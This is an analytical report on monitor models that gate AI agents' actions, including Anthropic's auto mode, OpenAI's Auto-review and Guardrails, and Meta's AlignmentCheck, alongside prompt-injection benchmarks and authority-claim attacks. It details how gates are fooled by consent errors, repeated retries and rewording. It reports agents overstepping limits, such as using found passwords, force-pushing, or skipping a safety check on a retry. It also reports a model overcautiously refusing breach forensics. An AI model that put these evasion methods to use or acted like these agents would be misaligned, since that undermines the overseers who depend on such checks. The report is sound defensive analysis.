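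The test was fairly easy for the checks. All the attacks followed one well-known pattern, and the runs were recordings, so no attacker could respond to being blocked. The scoring also counted an attack as prevented if a check flagged the run at any point, apparently even after the harmful action. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them hostile, AlignmentCheck with the same model detected just over 83% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

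### OpenAI's Guardrails check

OpenAI's Guardrails is a library of checks that developers can add to their agents. *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that runs before and after each tool call. Before the call, a prompted model compares the call with the user's goal. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money, the check flags the transfer. After the call, the model looks for returned data unrelated to the request, such as a bank balance in a weather report. According to another part of OpenAI's documentation, the software by default blocks the offending call or output and lets the agent continue.

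The model rates its confidence that the action is misaligned from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. It can also record its observation and the evidence for its verdict, but OpenAI recommends turning this off in production. Turning it off cut the median delay by 40% on average and, according to OpenAI, left detection as good as before. A typical check still takes about 1.5 seconds with the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 4 seconds with the larger GPT-5. An agent that makes several hundred tool calls would spend many minutes waiting.

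OpenAI first tested the check on 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, half of which contained a misaligned action. At a 1% false-positive rate, the default model caught 98.6% of the bad cases. A later version of OpenAI's page reports results on 1,046 records from AgentDojo and 537 synthetic ones. At the same false-positive rate, GPT-5 caught 58.5% of the bad cases and the default model caught none.

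Much of this collapse comes from the small size of the test. Only 97 of the new records were harmless, so a single false alarm exceeds 1%. The measure is therefore the share of attacks the check catches with no false alarms, and one harmless record with a very high score is enough to ruin the result. OpenAI's other figures imply that the default model caught at least 95% of the attacks with one or two false alarms. That is a respectable result, but 97 harmless records are too few to show whether the false-positive rate in real use would be 0.5% or 3%. An agent making 200 harmless calls would trigger about one false alarm at the lower rate and six at the higher.

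Like AlignmentCheck, the Guardrails check passes actions that plausibly serve the user's goal. OpenAI's example of a bad case is an agent that looks up the user's bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. That mismatch is far more obvious than a wrong account number.

### Which actions reach auto mode's gate

Auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code feature, combines an input screen with a gate. As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, the gate guards against four causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the goal but acts without permission, such as by using a password it happened to find. An agent may also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, be hijacked by an injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't see the last of these in practice. The gate is supposed to block the action whatever the cause, but Anthropic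 tuned it for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

The input screen scans tool results, including files, web pages and command output. If something looks like an injection, the screen adds a note that warns the agent to distrust the content and follow only the user's request. The agent still reads the suspicious text, so a false alarm does little harm, but a real injection can work if the agent ignores the warning.

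Sending every action to the gate would be slow, so Claude Code sorts them into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a rule. Claude Code suspends any such rule that is broad enough to run arbitrary code, for example one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a record of changes.
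3. Everything else goes to the gate. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The second tier leaves a gap, since a hijacked agent could write malicious code into the project and leave someone else to run it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the gate now blocks the agent from committing or publishing a change that would send secrets out when the code runs, which partly closes the gap.

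For an action in the third tier, the gate receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes all tool results and all other text the agent wrote, including the descriptions it attaches to its commands. Anthropic excludes the agent's text because it might lead the gate to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action.

The gate is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the gate has to assess the script's contents. It then checks the action against more than twenty rules, including rules on sending data outside, disabling logs and deploying to a live system. Next it considers a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

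Anthropic gives an example of a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this because the agent guessed which job the user meant, and that job might belong to someone else.

### A fast stage and a slow one

The gate, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to block when unsure. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully, and its second verdict decides whether the action runs. Because only the final instruction differs, the server can reuse most of its work from the first stage.

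Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data.

| | False positives, real calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage only reviews actions that the first has flagged. It can cancel a block but never add one, so false positives can only fall and false negatives can only rise. If F₁ is the first stage's false-negative rate and r is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage lets through, then

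overall false-negative rate = F₁ + (1 − F₁) × r.

The first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, and the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage therefore released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had flagged (solving 17% = 6.6% + 93.4% × r for r). For data theft, it released about 4%. It also cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, so its reasoning mostly separated harmless actions from dangerous ones.

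Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would make auto mode unusable. Auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocked actions in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. OpenAI similarly let a model that reviews code miss somewhat more problems so that people would keep using it.

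The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about 9 misses out of 52. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is larger, and its commands are often written to disguise what they do, but these attempts may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

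None of the three sets measures how well auto mode resists injected text from start to finish. The data-theft set comes closest, because many injections try to make an agent send out private data. But it doesn't test whether the input screen detects an injection, or whether an attacker could steer the agent towards an action that the gate would allow.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had told the agent to clean up a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code. The agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of those changes. The gate identified the force-push but treated the cleanup request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar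 one later.

Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the gate's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The instructions are hard to get right because people rarely spell out what they are authorising. A gate that requires explicit permission for every detail will block work the user obviously wanted, but one that accepts a general request as permission lets the agent justify almost anything that seems related.

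The same weakness could help an attacker. Suppose a user says "do what the email asks" and the email asks for a confidential file. The user's instruction appears to cover any action, but the gate can't read the email to find out what the sender wanted. Its only protection is to judge whether a sensible user would have meant to include that file.

Anthropic has since made the rules for consent stricter. According to the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants to allow a force-push also has to name the branch it would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that one action.

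Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of hard denials, which are actions the gate should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. For these actions, the gate does not have to judge whether the user consented. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule prevents a consent error only when the gate correctly places the action in that category.

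### Subagents and repeated refusals

Claude Code can start subagents, which each do part of a job. In a subagent's conversation, the main agent's instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be. A gate reading only that conversation would treat everything the main agent had asked for as authorised by the user. In auto mode, the gate therefore checks each task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said.

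The gate then reviews the subagent's actions in the usual way. When the subagent finishes, the gate reviews everything it did again, in case the subagent read an injection while working. If something looks wrong, auto mode attaches a warning to the results instead of discarding them. The main agent then has to decide what to do with results from a subagent that an attacker may control.

When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. This makes occasional false positives tolerable, because the agent can often finish the task differently. But it also gives a hijacked agent another try. Auto mode limits these tries by pausing after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total and asking the user to decide.

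In March, Claude Code ended the process at this point if it was running unattended. According to the current documentation, an unattended run now continues if it has no other way to request permission. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent can keep proposing others, so the limit no longer stops an agent that repeatedly tests what the second model will approve.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

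OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its programming agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a set of limits on files and network access that ordinary software enforces. Auto-review runs only when Codex needs to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this happens when Codex requests wider permissions for a command, the sandbox blocks a network request, or Codex tries to edit a file outside the permitted folders. Some calls to outside tools and a browser's first visit to a new domain can also trigger a review. Before Auto-review, Codex stopped to ask the user about these actions.

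The reviewer is a second Codex agent. It receives the exact action that needs approval and a shortened record of the conversation, which typically includes the user's messages, the first agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It doesn't receive the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, but it rarely does.

The reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking set to a low level of reasoning. It weighs the likely effect of the action against the security policy and the user's intentions. In OpenAI's own use of the feature, the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough (OpenAI, 2026). It therefore also has to judge whether the user has consented, and could make the same kind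 of mistake as auto mode's gate.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, compared with 3 times here. Most of the reduction in reviews came from the sandbox, which allowed nearly 93% of the actions without involving the second model.

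In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved themselves. If the users were always right, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 0.9%. But users who click "approve" from habit will have let some dangerous actions through, so a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been right.

Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refused. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic actions caused by injections. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack: running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that its researchers often agreed. If so, part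 of the fall reflects disagreement over what the test should count as dangerous.

On a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1%. A run counted as a success if the reviewer refused at least one action in it. This is an easier standard than catching each dangerous action, because an agent that takes ten suspicious steps gives the reviewer ten chances to succeed. A run might also count as a success when the reviewer refused only a step that came after the damage.

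OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these weaknesses, but don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. The reviewer also can't stop an agent from doing harm inside the sandbox, because it is never sent the actions taken there.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. It interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a specific refusal, but the action goes back to the reviewer with a note of the user's approval. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy forbids that kind of override.

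### What each input costs

The two products, as their developers described them in spring 2026, differ mainly in which actions they review and how much the gate reads.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those outside the first two tiers | Those that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| User's messages and tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results | No | Yes, where relevant |
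| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 |

The published results don't show whether Anthropic's auto mode or OpenAI's Auto-review is the better design. Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and Auto-review missed 9.7%, but Anthropic tested on 52 real cases and OpenAI on synthetic ones. The false-positive rates are also hard to compare, because Auto-review handles only the actions that the sandbox won't allow, which are probably harder to judge than the average tool call. Anthropic later reported an outside test in which fewer injections succeeded against auto mode, but that test compared whole products, which also had different agents.

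Anthropic tested several choices of input on its own gate. Adding both the agent's prose and the tool results made the gate worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own view of events. The result gives some support to auto mode's design, but Anthropic published no figures for it. Because the test added both kinds of text together, it can't show which of them made the gate worse. Perhaps a gate could use tool results well if it didn't also have to read the agent's explanations.

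Anthropic also tried giving the gate only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This produced the fewest false negatives, but the gate blocked actions that users had clearly requested, because it could recognise a dangerous command but couldn't check whether the user had asked for it.

Leaving out the agent's prose discards some useful evidence. If an agent writes that it is sending a file because of instructions on a web page, AlignmentCheck can detect the injection from that sentence alone, while auto mode's gate has to detect it from the action. Anthropic suggests using a separate monitor to read the agent's reasoning, so that the monitor can catch hostile plans behind harmless-looking actions and the gate can catch harmful actions whose motive the agent has concealed.

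Hiding tool results from the gate prevents an attacker from using them to write to it directly. The gate often doesn't need those results. If an attacker plants instructions in a file for the agent to post its passwords to a website, the gate can refuse the upload without knowing about the file, because the user never asked for the upload. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still influence what the gate reads through the agent's tool calls, but that is harder than writing to the gate directly.

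The drawback is that auto mode's gate can't check where a value came from. If the user never mentioned a particular job number, the gate can't distinguish a number the agent found in a reliable list from one it made up. With the electricity bill, it would have to either allow payment to whichever account the agent chose or block payment to any account the user hasn't named. Auto-review's reviewer could check the bill, but it would also read the attacker's sentence.

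For example, a command may refer to a folder through a variable, a name that stands for the folder's real location. Under auto mode's current rules, the gate blocks a forced deletion of everything in that folder if the text available to the gate doesn't show what the variable stands for. The agent can try again with the full location written out. This takes an extra step, but the gate can then judge the deletion without reading any tool output.

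Ordinary software can also collect facts for the gate. When a command might discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether the project has any and passes the result to the gate. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, since the same upload may be routine in one case and a leak in the other. These checks give the gate information that it couldn't get from the command, without relying on the attacker's description. However, developers have to anticipate which facts will matter, and checking a code repository won't show whose account number is on an electricity bill.

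## What a claim of priority or authority does to a model

The attacker who tampered with the electricity bill could give a new account number and add that the payment is due today, that the supplier's finance director ordered the change of account, and that the customer has already agreed to it by phone. Wording that claims urgency, rank or permission for the instruction it accompanies is a priority label. Such a label is easy to write, and any model that reads the bill has to decide how much weight to give it.

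### Urgency, rank and consent

The approving model must check whether the customer agreed to pay this account. Claims that the payment is urgent or that a finance director ordered it don't show this. A payment due today can still go to the wrong account, and a finance director who can direct the supplier's staff has no authority over the customer's money. The bill's only evidence of the customer's agreement is a stranger's report of a phone call, and the model can't tell whether the call took place by reading the bill more carefully.

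The three are easy to confuse because they occur together in most offices, where a manager who calls a job urgent usually has the right to assign it. Attackers also combine them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) sorts attacks by the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, and its example of authority is a fake policy notice in a calendar entry, which also creates urgency. *ContextLure* (2026) treats urgency and priority as separate dimensions when generating test attacks.

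Even when nobody is attacking, an agent whose designer tells it that its task is urgent and must be completed can take this as permission for offensive operations. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a study by the security company Irregular of agents that turned to hacking, lists such motivational instructions among the common factors. The designer did write the instruction, and the task may have been urgent, but neither means that the designer consented to hacking.

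### AgentDojo's "important message"

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of a priority label, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers gave agents 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They combined these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Ordinary code checked whether the attacker had succeeded, because an injection that worked on the agent might also have worked on a model acting as judge.

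Their main attack was a message marked as important and signed in the user's name. It presented the attacker's goal as an extra job to do before the user's own. On GPT-4o, the agent they studied most closely, this worked in 47.7% of cases. A bare to-do item with the same goal worked in 3.7%, and an order to ignore previous instructions in 5.4%. (One table in the paper gives 57.7% for the important message, probably by mistake, since the other figures fit 47.7%.)

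The word "important" can't explain much of this difference. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a template from InjecAgent, an older benchmark. That template opens with the same word in capitals, but it worked in only 5.7% of cases. The more successful message was longer and more polite, claimed to come from the user, and left the user's task in place. The two messages differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which differences mattered.

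A second experiment changed only the names in the message:

| Names in the message | Attack success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Neither user nor model | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

The margin of error on the main result is about four percentage points either way, so correct names made no clear difference. A wrong name halved the attack's success. AgentDojo's system prompt gives the user's name, so GPT-4o had the information needed to detect the wrong signature. Its response apparently depended in part on whether the message fitted its supposed author, which is better than obeying anything marked important. But an attacker who emails someone usually knows their name, so a correct name is very weak evidence that the user wrote the message.

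The same attack succeeded in 33.9% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.3% against Claude 3 Opus and 1.0% against Cohere's Command R+. The attack often had low success rates against the weakest models. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that such models may try to follow the attacker's instruction and fail, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model resisted the attack.

Newer models have had time to learn what AgentDojo's messages look like, and Ye and colleagues suspected that models resist common attacks largely by memorising them. Ma and colleagues warn that a defence can score well on AgentDojo's fixed texts by reacting to their superficial features. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo and found that their behaviour varied substantially.

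*Hidden in Memory* (2026) provides more recent evidence on wording. It studied agents that keep notes from one conversation to the next, and tested five phrasings of a planted request to save a note for the attacker. Each figure below covers 120 attempts.

| Wording of the request | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent command | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
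| Request to remember | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Minimal note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect suggestion | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Two of these models obeyed the urgent command nearly every time, but they also obeyed the plain request to save, so urgency could hardly raise their success rates. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 left a higher rate possible, and with it the urgent version succeeded 17 times and the plain one 29. That difference could partly be chance, but it would also fit Anthropic's practice of training Claude on injections that appear urgent or official. In this test, urgency mattered far less than whether the text clearly requested an action that the agent had a tool for.

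A claim of authority appeared to help slightly more in another comparison. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested authoritative, neutral, helpful and role-playing versions of an injection, and the neutral one succeeded least often, at 25%. The researchers nevertheless suspect that an instruction that seems to follow naturally from the agent's last step would beat all four, because the model would have less reason to notice an outsider's order, but they had not tested this.

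### Social rank against system roles

An injected claim of authority competes with instructions that have a formal rank. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how well models followed that rank when no such claim was present. They gave models two demands that no answer could satisfy together, such as a system message requiring at least ten sentences and a user request for a blog post of fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, swapped which demand had the higher rank to make 1,200 cases, and checked the answers with ordinary code.

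The six models satisfied a single demand 75–91% of the time. When two demands conflicted, the models obeyed only the system message 9.6–45.8% of the time on average. Telling the model that it must always follow the system's demand often raised this rate, but the highest, from GPT-4o, was still only 63.8%. The models seldom mentioned the conflict, so a user would usually have had no warning that the model hadn't followed the system's demand.

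Geng and colleagues then removed the formal ranks and put both demands into one user message, each with a social cue. They attributed the two demands to a chief executive and an intern, to an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the share of answers that satisfied only the demand favoured by the cues.

| Model | System over user | Authority | Expertise | Consensus |
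|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Every social cue scored higher than the formal roles. In the version of their paper presented at a conference in January 2026, Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb social hierarchies from the human writing in their early training, and that these hierarchies may influence behaviour more than the safeguards added later.

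That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. No model had to choose between a chief executive's demand and a system message, so the experiment doesn't show that a claim of rank would override a developer's instructions. A model that ignored the cues could also score up to 50%, because each demand carried the favoured cue in half of the cases. Only four of the nine social scores are higher than that. One of them, Claude's 53.2% for consensus, is the average of 75.6% with the demands in one order and 30.8% in the other, so the order affected Claude's choices more than the appeal to experts did. Some of the improvement over the first column probably came from putting both demands in the same message.

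GPT-4o-mini's scores are harder to explain away because all three exceed 50%. The model did respond to the labels, at least on harmless matters such as the length of a blog post. These are 2024 models, and OpenAI has trained later ones much more heavily on conflicts between roles.

If social cues strongly affect a model's internal activity, developers might hope to use that effect to make models follow the system prompt. *Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 follow-up, tried this by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations. The researchers derived the pattern from the difference between the model's activations for consensus and for formal roles. Adding it strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, system or user. Random patterns also increased compliance, so the experiment did not find a pattern that specifically controls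 how a model responds to authority.

### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report from Cisco's threat-research group, examined prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed, from tools including Claude Code and Codex. Most of the time, the hacker simply said that they were allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate encoding or trickery. Many hackers claimed to own the computers they were targeting, or described the job as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems.

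In one case, an operator wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses under the name of a website called Tubely. The model objected that people in one of the datasets had never signed up to the site, and compared the plan to phishing. The operator then claimed to have had about 50 million users. The model accepted this without evidence and concluded that the ethical problem had disappeared. The datasets' names pointed to other companies, but the model dismissed them as internal labels, an explanation that the operator had never offered and that the datasets contradicted.

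Another operator wrote the claim into the model's persistent memory, including a statement that all targets were approved in advance, so that it applied to every later session. Some models asked for proof, such as a link to the bug bounty programme or a written description of what the company had authorised. But sometimes repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was enough to make them continue.

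These were direct requests from users, not injections, and the logs came from people who carelessly exposed them. They show that plain claims can work, but not how often they fail. It is also hard for a model to reject all such claims, because many people who make them are telling the truth. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos says the models are in a difficult position because they also have to help people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

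### How a label reaches the gate

Whether a label is evidence depends on how often it accompanies attacks compared with honest requests:

odds of an attack, given the label = odds beforehand × (share of attacks with the label ÷ share of honest requests with the label).

In ordinary writing, people who mention a director's approval probably have it most of the time, so a model could learn to associate such claims with orders worth following. An attacker can exploit that association by adding the claim every time. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 emailed payment requests is fraudulent, and that 90% of the fraudulent ones but only 10% of the honest ones mention a director's approval. The claim then raises the odds of fraud ninefold, from 1:999 to 9:999, so an approving model that treated it as a sign of honesty would be making a mistake. But blocking every request that makes the claim would also be a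 poor policy, because more than 99% of them would still be honest.

An attacker can most directly influence the approving model through text that it reads. OpenAI's Auto-review can receive relevant tool outputs, so it might read the finance director's supposed order on the electricity bill. That order proves nothing, but it may mention something that the model can check, such as an earlier letter about the new account. If a message in a tool result claims to come from the user, as AgentDojo's did, that is usually a reason to distrust it, because users give the agent instructions in their own messages. There are honest exceptions, such as a to-do list that the user wrote and asked the agent to work through.

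A gate that never sees the bill can still read the attacker's claim in the agent's justification. If the agent writes that the customer has approved the new account, the claim appears as the agent's own finding, with no sign of where it came from. The Tubely case suggests that a model may even add supporting reasons. The justification is good evidence of what the agent believes, but it doesn't show that the customer approved anything. Auto mode removes such justifications, but an attacker might still get a claim into an argument of the tool call, such as the reference field of a payment.

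The label could also look like consent from the user if a gate treats the agent's saved notes as the user's standing wishes. The tests in *Hidden in Memory* suggest that an outsider can sometimes get a note saved, and a note granting permission would then outlast the email or web page it came from. A note can be evidence of consent only if ordinary software keeps a separate record of who asked for it.

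Even a genuine message from the user can mislead the approving model. If the user says a job is urgent and must be finished tonight, that gives some latitude in most offices, but it doesn't name any risky action. Auto mode's gate has already inferred too much consent from vague requests, and an urgent tone could plausibly make that mistake more likely.

### Authority by channel

The obvious remedy is to judge an instruction's authority by the channel it came through rather than by its content. An instruction then counts as the user's only if the runtime received it as a user message, no matter how an email is worded. An attacker can copy a manager's style but can't easily send a message from the user's own session, so the channel, unlike a label in the text, is evidence of who sent the instruction.

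In a real emergency, a hosting company might email a small firm to warn, correctly, that one of its access keys has leaked and should be replaced within the hour. The firm's agent reads the inbox and can replace keys, but its user has just boarded a flight. Under the channel rule, the agent flags the message for the user and leaves the key alone, so a thief has all evening to use it. If the agent instead obeys emails like this one, a forger can send the same warning about a safe key and take down the firm's website by getting the agent to replace it.

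Disbelieving true requests has already caused trouble. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's main cloud language model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. That request presumably came from the company's own staff through the proper channel. A channel can identify the customer, but it can't show whether the customer is investigating an attack or preparing one. The same limit applies to the people in the Talos logs, who were the users and may have been lying.

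The best defense of the channel rule is that the agent can check the email's warning instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. It can open the hosting company's control panel, using an address the firm saved earlier rather than one given in the email, and look for the same warning. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, an October 2026 blog post from the consultancy Convective, compares this to how help desks learned to handle callers who claimed authority. They called back on known numbers and checked for a ticket, because hiring more suspicious staff hadn't solved the problem.

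Confirmation takes time, and sometimes the delay matters. Let p be the probability that the notice is genuine, H the harm from obeying a forgery, and d the harm from delay if the notice is genuine. If the check is reliable, confirming first is better than obeying at once when

p × d < (1 − p) × H.

Suppose p is 99% and H is £50,000. Obeying at once then costs £500 on average. If checking the control panel takes two minutes and d is £100, confirming costs £99. But if the model can confirm only by waiting for the user's plane to land, and d is £20,000, confirming costs £19,800, so obeying at once is cheaper on average. A claim of rank raises the reader's estimate of p and a claim of urgency raises its estimate of d, so both make confirmation look like a waste of time. A claim that the user has already consented makes confirmation look unnecessary.

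A separate confirmation can show whether the claim is true only if it is quick enough and the attacker doesn't control it. A phone number in the suspicious email doesn't meet the second condition, and neither does the control panel if the attacker has broken into the hosting account. Asking the user is independent of the email, but a user with approval fatigue may not read the question closely.

The firm could also grant the authority beforehand through its own channel, with a system prompt that lets the agent replace any key the control panel lists as leaked. The email would then only prompt the agent to check the panel. This works for emergencies that the firm has foreseen. It doesn't help when a user has told the agent to do whatever an email asks, because that instruction also came through the right channel.

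## Why rewording can change the gate's verdict

An attacker whose claim of urgency fails can make a different claim or try a plain request. The money would still go to the same place, but the verdict can change because the gate is a language model, and its verdicts depend on the wording it receives as well as the effect of the action.

### Same effect, different verdict

Rewording a request or an action changes how it reads but not its effect. If a gate allows one version and blocks another, one of the verdicts must be wrong, provided that both versions would have the same effect and the user has authorised the same things in both cases. The second condition is needed because what the user has authorised can change while the effect stays the same. For example, if the user writes that the electricity supplier has a new account and gives its number, the gate should allow a payment to that account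 that it was right to block a minute earlier.

The attacker can word the injected sentence on the electricity bill as an order to pay another account or as a routine notice of new bank details. An agent that acts on either version will write the same tool call, which pays £84 to the attacker's account. A gate that reads only the user's request and the call therefore gets the same input in both cases, but one that also reads the bill gets different input and may reach a different verdict.

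The agent's justification can also vary: it might say that this is the account on the bill, or that the supplier has confirmed a change of bank. The attacker doesn't write the justification but can influence it, because agents often repeat claims from documents they have read. The wording of the justification matters only for gates that read the agent's prose.

The agent can also reach the same result through a different action. It could save the attacker's account in the address book under the supplier's name, then pay the supplier by name. This changes the tool calls themselves, so it isn't strictly rewording, and every gate receives different input. A gate that judges each call separately has to detect the fraud from either an address book edit or a payment to a familiar name. Agents sometimes look for another route even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic gives the example of an agent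 whose deployment command failed a safety check and which then retried with an option that skipped the check.

Some disagreement between verdicts is due to chance, since a model can give two different answers to the same text. Anyone testing the effect of rewording first has to measure how often the verdict changes when the same input is repeated, and then attribute only the changes above that rate to rewording.

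### Three premises

The case for expecting an attack to get through runs as follows:

1. The gate's verdict depends on text that the attacker can influence.
2. Among wordings with the same effect, the gate allows some and blocks others.
3. The attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to pass.

So some wording is likely to pass the gate. The premises don't determine how many tries this takes, and a gate that takes ten thousand tries to get past is far more useful than one that takes ten. Developers can also make each premise less likely to hold by hiding untrusted text from the gate, training the gate to judge effects, or limiting the number of tries.

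### Hiding the attacker's text

Auto mode removes tool results so that the gate can't react to their text. If the developer also removes the agent's prose, the gate receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, so rewording the bill or the justification has no direct effect on the verdict.

How much influence the attacker keeps depends on the tool. A payment call that contains only an amount and an account number leaves no room for persuasion, but a shell command leaves plenty, because there are many ways to write the same operation and its file names and comments can be misleading. Anthropic covers some of these cases by instructing its gate to treat several commands joined together as one action and, if a script assembles a command from pieces, to judge the assembled command. The gate still has to work out from text what the command will do.

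With the simple payment call, hiding the bill from the gate prevents rewording from changing the verdict, but it also leaves the gate without the information needed to distinguish the honest payment from the fraudulent one. That may be a good tradeoff for a programming agent, where an upload of passwords looks wrong whatever prompted it, but it's a poor one for paying bills.

The attacker also keeps some control over what the agent does, because rewording the injected text may lead the agent to propose a different action, which the gate may allow. Hiding tool results also doesn't help when the user pastes in the attacker's instructions.

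### How much wording changes a verdict

Most of the evidence on whether verdicts vary with wording comes from safety judges, which are models that label a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight of them on 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals. The study placed a short fixed text before or after each reply, using nine such texts in all. The reply itself stayed the same, so its content couldn't account for a change of verdict. The study also measured how often each judge's verdict changed when the input didn't.

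Most judges' verdicts hardly changed. But one addition turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", although repeating the same input changed its verdict only 0.5% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced the 19.9% to just 18.2%, because the judge usually repeated its mistake. The same addition changed only 0.4% of Claude's verdicts. A different addition got 12.3% of harmful replies past Llama Guard 4, which companies use as a filter, while another deployed guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was unaffected.

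Some of the added texts made a claim about the reply, which a judge could have treated as evidence. Texts that changed only the tone had much less effect, flipping at most 2.1% of verdicts. That was still several times the rate at which the vulnerable judges' verdicts changed when they judged the same input again.

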